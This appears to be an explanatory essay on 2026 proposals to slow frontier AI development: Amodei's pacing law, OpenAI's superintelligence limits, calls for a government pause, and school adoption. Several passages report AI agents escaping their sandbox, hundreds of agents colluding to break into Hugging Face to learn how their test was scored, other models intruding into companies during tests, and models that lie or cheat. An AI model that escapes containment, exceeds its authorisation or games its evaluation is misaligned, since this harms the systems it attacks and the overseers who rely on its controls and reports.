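# Slowing frontier AI: the calls for a slowdown, and whether developers, governments or users such as schools should set the pace

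## What it means to slow AI development, release or adoption

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do this work, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026, the heads of several of these companies, more than a thousand of their employees and some outside campaigners argued for slowing the work down. Some opponents rejected any slowdown. Others objected that companies with products to sell should not set the pace, and wanted the institutions that use AI, especially schools, to decide how quickly to adopt it.

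People use "slowing AI" to mean at least three things. Development means training and improving models, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Release means making a model available to customers or the public. Adoption means an institution or person deciding to use a released model. News coverage can easily blur these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two days later, in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) described the essay as a call for companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools. A company could do what Gibson described by withholding finished models while training new ones at full speed, but that would not meet Amodei's request. The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. It usually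 means release, but some writers also use it for work a model does inside the company.

### From a training run to a classroom

OpenAI's Astra models, the first of which went on sale in September 2026, illustrate how a model gets from development to release. Development begins with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which computers adjust the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts a huge body of text well. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and finish tasks, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, in its largest training run up to then.

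The developer controls the training schedule and can start later. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Governments could also slow training by capping the computing power used to train a model or by forbidding particular runs. Amodei prefers to let regulators block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Customers have no direct say in training and can only affect the revenue that helps pay for it.

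A developer's staff can use a new model before any customer does. They use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, to write software and run experiments, including those that lead to the next model. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Researchers call the use of AI to build better AI "recursive self-improvement", and describe it as "full" when no human needs to take part.

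A developer can slow this step by keeping a new model away from its own researchers for a while. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. How much either rule would slow a company depends on how often it finishes a new model. If it finished one every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 per cent of the interval and a 90-day wait about 75 per cent, and its researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Nobody outside the company can see this step unless the company gives them access or a government requires it to. La Nación reported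 in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that Amodei's proposed law would make developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as those of sale.

Outsiders have had the most ways to intervene at the release stage. The company chooses the release date, the customers and which functions to enable, but a court can intervene. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, has asked for a temporary injunction against the release of new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Legislators could also require tests. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

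Schools and universities can delay or limit students' use of a model after its release. OpenAI released a later model in the family, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists subscribers to Edu, OpenAI's plan for educational institutions, among those who could use it that same day. Before students can use the model through Edu, someone at a university or school district has to buy the plan, and an administrator has to open accounts and choose which functions students get. The administrator can also block AI services on the school's network and on the devices it lends out. A teacher can still require an essay to be written by hand, but none of these people controls a student's own phone at home.

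### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a halt to specified AI work, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Its effect depends almost entirely on which work it covers. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got round the block and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, as Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The pause covered several kinds of work at OpenAI but did not bind its rivals.

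Campaigners want a pause that covers every frontier developer. If it stopped only the training of larger models, customers would keep the models already on sale, and researchers could keep looking for better ways to use existing models. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a wider pause, covering all AI research and development.

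Anthropic's six-week postponement is also a pause, though a narrow one. It delays the pretraining of one model, while smaller-scale research inside the company continues, as UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Because the pause is narrow, Amodei could announce it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the same essay in which he called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable."

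He argues instead for pacing, which means holding progress below the fastest rate technically possible while training and release continue and capabilities keep rising. Ways to do this include waiting periods and rules that tie each gain in capability to a gain in safety. The size of the slowdown can vary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rule that halved this rate would return the company to roughly its 2025 speed.

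A rule of that sort needs an agreed measure of speed, and the industry does not have one yet. OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity that models reach in pretraining, as the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a regulator could in principle track how quickly it falls. But a developer can also make a model more capable after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or better tools, and pretraining perplexity would not reflect those gains.

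A ban forbids a stated kind of AI work or use and has no end date. Legislators can attach a condition for lifting it, which makes it nearly the same as an open-ended pause. As with a pause, what a ban covers matters more than what it is called. A ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would still allow companies to sell today's chatbots, while a school board's ban on chatbots would not affect the laboratories trying to build superintelligence.

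### When one step slows and the others do not

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. She added that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe inside the company, but sets an extremely high bar for what it ships to users, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The decision stopped the release but not the underlying work, since OpenAI planned to keep the base of the model and put it through more reinforcement learning for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable.

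OpenAI had also paused the training of its strongest models that week, which complicates the case slightly. But that pause followed the escape of 20 September, which involved a different model, and it was too short to prevent the next release. Fifty days after the news of the cancelled release, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as the company's new frontier model. The release dates alone would show a delay of a few weeks, but not how fast OpenAI's research was moving.

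Anthropic told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, new versions of its existing models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece by Tech Trenches, drew attention to this sequence. Customers saw no slowdown, although the company had delayed the start of its next generation of models.

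A school district can decline to buy GPT-6.2 Astra, which is already on sale to educational institutions, or block it on school devices. Millions of other people can still use the model, and OpenAI's research continues as before. The district's decision affects only its own classrooms, but it takes effect at once and doesn't need the agreement of any company or of Congress. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, applied to every possible customer, and no customer took part in it.

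### The calls for a slowdown, in order

- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **October 2025:** signatories of a statement from the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has broad scientific and public support.
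- **July 2026:** in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei proposed that companies, and then governments, hold back the rate of progress.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei outlined a law for the same purpose and announced Anthropic's training delay.
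- **During 2026:** school authorities in New York and Los Angeles restricted AI in their schools.

Of these, only the school restrictions concern adoption. The employees asked for the least. As Business Standard pointed out, they called only for the means to slow later models if needed, not for a pause or for slowing today's models.

### Four positions and how they combine

One camp wants AI companies to slow down together under the same limits, so that no company loses out by being cautious. Another wants governments to impose a pause. A third wants no slowdown. The fourth wants adopters to set their own pace, regardless of what the companies do.

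Both the company-led plan and the government pause involve the state, since Amodei wants his limits written into law, with regulators who can block a training run. The two plans differ over whether work at the frontier should continue while the limits apply. They can't both be followed at the same time, but a person can support them in sequence. Lifland, for example, would pause now, use the time to seek an international agreement that includes China, and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei and the pause camp may also have room to agree. His stated objections to a pause include the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If he would, part of his disagreement with the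 pause camp is about whether such an agreement can be reached.

Opposition to any slowdown of development rules out both of these plans, but not slow adoption. A parent can want the laboratories to work at full speed on new medicines and still want a ten-year-old to learn long division without a chatbot, and a supporter of a global pause can want the same for the child. Adopters' choice conflicts with the no-slowdown camp only where that camp also wants schools and employers to adopt AI quickly. It conflicts with the two plans for slowing development only when its supporters offer it as a replacement, because slower buying by schools and other users would then have to change what the laboratories do.

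## The AI companies' case for slowing together

The people at AI companies who want a slowdown argue that the leading developers should slow down together. The companies' models now do part of the research that leads to the next models, so capabilities improve faster than before. People still need time to find out how a new model behaves and correct what is wrong with it. A company that stopped alone to do this would risk falling behind its rivals.

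### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It argues that nobody has that option today because the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

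Many signatories are senior. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei signed too. Some added comments in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out that prominent figures in AI, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already publicly supported being able to slow down.

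### Amodei's September essay

Two months later, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough, and he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. Second, in the July attack on the company Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

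He did not support a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He objected that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. He compared studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, so time spent studying them would now be useful.

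Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI. The slowdown needed depends on how near those critical levels are. If models would otherwise reach them in one year, developers would have to halve the rate of progress to gain one more year, or cut it to a third to gain two. If the levels are four years away, cutting the rate by a fifth would gain a year.

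Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, so that others can verify that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need help from governments to do this, because competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but an agreement on speed would be hard to keep if outsiders couldn't check whether companies were following it.

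### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the companies' own figures, such as OpenAI's count of agent workdays, describe how much work they hand to AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But a laboratory can produce far more code without finding better ways to train a model. Anthropic staff also estimated, in informal polls in October, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

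For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR looked at how quickly the company's models were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed researchers and saw results for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

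There are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic's rate of improvement has lastingly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later year look fast. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate how much models have improved at open-ended work. The result also depends a good deal on unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

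Outsiders can't settle this by checking METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

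There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic sped up, but only weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much. A single year also can't show whether the faster rate will last. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants, so full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. Waiting for clearer numbers also has a drawback. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined public models and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

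### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The agents were taking a test of their cybersecurity skills at the time. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

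The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried about a similar group with greater skill. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one man's forecast, and it depends on how fast capabilities are growing, so his second reason for slowing down relies heavily on his first.

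He also says that OpenAI is not the only company with this problem, and incidents at other companies support him. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google reported that Gemini had done the same to three companies during a test in May. Meta's Muse model got into another company's systems, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access.

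The test's poor isolation explains how an agent got out, but not why hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody wanted. A company can fix the isolation through better engineering without slowing its research. The cooperation came from how the developer trained the agents, and correcting that takes research. The incident therefore supports the claim that current training methods have a serious fault more strongly than the claim that a year or two would be enough to fix it.

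### Why one company does not slow alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The table gives invented values for each outcome. A's value comes first in each cell, and a higher number is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing ahead. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. The same holds for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down wouldn't change the outcome, because each company would still gain by breaking it. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice in both cases, since racing would then bring 2 against a rival that slows and −1 against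 one that races.

The 4 for racing ahead of a slower rival may be too high, though. Leaders who fear losing control of their own models might value that outcome at only 2. A's best choice would then be to do whatever B does. Neither company would need the threat of a penalty to slow down, but each would need good evidence that the other was slowing too. OpenAI's complaint sounds like this second version. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported the company's statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each held back some training without waiting for the others, which is hard to explain if racing is always the better choice.

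A delay can still erode a company's lead. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Someone can also want everyone to slow down and still join the race, as Elon Musk did. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

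Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score finishes first and wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

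When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can lose by being too cautious. Call its lead in skill d, its safety level x and the enmity between the teams e. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is x(1 − e). If it instead wins by cutting its own safety level to just below x − d, its expected payoff is almost x − d. Winning this way is better for it whenever x − d is greater than x(1 − e), which means whenever x is greater than d/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead must therefore keep its safety level at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be fully safe.

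The real race differs from this because developers release one system after another, and there may be no single finishing line. But the model does explain why a close race is dangerous even when every team would rather avoid a disaster, and it suggests that companies can be more careful if they are less worried about losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so publishing scores without also agreeing on limits could make the race worse.

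Amodei has a more hopeful view of competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", Amodei wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company can attract recruits with a safety practice that they notice and that is easy to adopt, but it is much less clear that it could attract them by giving up its lead.

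### Five principles for a law

Anthropic has asked lawmakers for more as the year has gone on. It had mostly backed bills that required openness, such as California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June, when he called for mandatory tests, Amodei thought that openness was no longer enough, and he pointed to the effect of an early version of Mythos on cybersecurity. On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in detail:

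1. Developers must assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as for its release. They must also make public any serious incident that the model causes.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
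3. Developers must give independent evaluators access close to that of an employee.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. If a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting matching standards of safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

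The authorities could use either tests or capability thresholds to stop a model. After a test, they would have to find that the particular model was too dangerous. With a threshold, they would only need to show that the model had reached a given level of capability and that the developer's safeguards fell short of what that level requires. The threshold decision is simpler, provided that someone can define and measure the levels.

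The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's June framework defined these as developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It also proposed reviewing these thresholds every year, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power in future.

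Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law. The newsletter writer thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain an unwilling company. He can't see how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to try. Much would then depend on the power to block a model and on whether the agency had the staff and the courage to use that power.

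### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is the most specific of the five ideas, and the only one that specifies a number of days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait is useful because it stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

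How long the wait delays the next model depends on how much the new one would have helped. Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and that the company must wait w days. During the wait, its researchers do w days of work at the old speed. With the new model they would have done the same work in w/s days. The next model therefore comes w − w/s days later, or w(1 − 1/s), as long as it needs at least w days of research at the old speed. The values of s in this table are invented:

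| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old speed | 3 days | 14 days | 17 days | 21 days |
| 3 times the old speed | 9 days | 40 days | 50 days | 60 days |

A factor of 1.3 may be closer to present conditions than 3, because METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled covers the combined effect of several models over a year, while s measures only the step from one model to the next. At 1.3, a company that trained three frontier models a year would lose about ten days a year to the 14-day rule and about 52 days to a 75-day wait. Anthropic's own rule would hardly slow it today.

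The delay from a waiting period grows as models get better at research, but it can't exceed the wait itself. If a new model could do the research for its successor almost instantly, the 14-day rule would still allow up to 26 generations a year, and a 75-day rule fewer than five. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little now, but would slow it much more in the situation that Amodei fears most. It limits how often a company can move to a new generation but not how much each one can improve, so a company could respond by training fewer models with bigger advances in each. The wait also starts when training ends, so a law would have to specify whether a developer may use a half-trained model to work on its successor.

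The 14-day wait is meant both to slow the next model and to give human researchers time to study the new one. They get the full 14 days even when its successor arrives only three days later. If Anthropic finds that the new model, the strongest available, is safe to use internally, it can use it during the wait for safety and security research, but not for capabilities research.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

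OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

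Amodei wants time for alignment to catch up, so solving alignment would remove much of his reason for going slowly. But Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it, so a limit of this kind would still be needed after alignment was solved. Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he has also warned of power concentrating in one person or company. Perfectly obedient AI could make that danger worse.

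It is hard to say whether the proposal would slow anything soon. Altman and Brockman still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and a limit far above today's models would not affect the current pace. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't.

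They want to define the thresholds by perplexity, together with other tests. Pachocki suggested the measure on 22 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that he admitted it is difficult to compare between laboratories. A perplexity score depends on the text in the test and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so two companies can get different numbers from equally good models. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores over time. Outsiders can't verify them, because the company calculates them on its internal code.

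Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two companies disagree about enforcement. Amodei would have public authorities block a model, while Altman and Brockman would rely on standards that the laboratories share. They argue that such standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground, and that many companies can succeed without a single winner, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported. If the other developers agree, each may be willing to slow down once it can see the rest doing so, which would require figures that a rival could check. If instead one of them would gain by racing while the others held back, shared standards would need a penalty for breaking them, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

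## The case for a pause imposed by governments

Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's shared standards would both let models keep improving while the limits applied. Campaigners for a government pause think this only postpones the harm. Nobody knows how to keep a system much smarter than people under control, or how long it will take to find out, so they want frontier work to stop until someone does.

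Suppose developers at full speed would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years, and learning to control such a system would take 15. At half speed, they would reach it in year four, still 11 years too early. For the research to finish in time, they would have to slow to about 13 per cent of full speed, which is close to stopping. If the research took only three years, two-thirds of full speed would be slow enough. Anyone who chooses a pace is guessing at both timelines. A halt that lasts until a set condition is met avoids the guess, though somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met.

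### Why these campaigners expect control to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, make the starkest case for a pause in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, but good performance in training is weak evidence of what the model will pursue elsewhere. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar carried energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. If an AI far more capable than people picked up a similarly unintended preference in training, it might remove them as competitors or use up what they need to live.

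*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, adds evidence from existing models. Users can still trick these models into producing things their developers forbid, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite training meant to prevent this. The team expects much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

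That last step is the hardest to test. Faults in current models show that training is imprecise, but not that a later model's errors would be fatal. The case for a halt does not require certainty on this point, because Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify one. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

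Some people inside the companies hold similar views. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

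Hubinger's admission supports the case for a pause better than the resignation does. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He did leave before any of his shares vested, so he would not profit from talking up the company's value. But Coxon and Hubinger both said current models could not cause extinction, and their fears about later ones are forecasts.

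Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would recognise that point. Amodei says his objection to the 2023 letter is weaker now, because researchers could spend a halt studying current models. But they could not study anything that appears only in stronger ones. Amodei would therefore build stronger models gradually and study each one, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one of those models would kill everyone.

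### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

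The letter has 31,810 signatures. No leading laboratory paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and companies have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4. The letter set a minimum length for the pause and a task to complete during it, but did not say that the pause should continue if the task was unfinished. Yudkowsky refused to sign, and wrote in *Time* that month that the proposed pause was not enough.

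In the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the same institute replaced the fixed period with two conditions. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was simply a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

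No government has adopted the prohibition. The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify who would certify a scientific consensus or which current work counts as developing superintelligence. A company could therefore keep training larger models and say that none of them was superintelligent.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to close that gap in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by capabilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably have the first two, so whether the definition covers them depends on how many a system must have. The bill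 would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Congress could meet that condition by creating an agency, even if the problem of control were still unsolved.

### How an enforced pause would work

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provision limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic's June framework would begin to cover a developer. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

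To enforce the limit, the coalition would control the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives these times:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
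|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 400 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |

A small laboratory with 16 chips could therefore go uninspected with little risk to the ban. A large data centre could break the limit in an afternoon, so annual inspections there would be useless.

The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist. Police and intelligence agencies would look for them using compulsory registration, sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to build into them. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these can produce a more capable model from the same number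 of operations.

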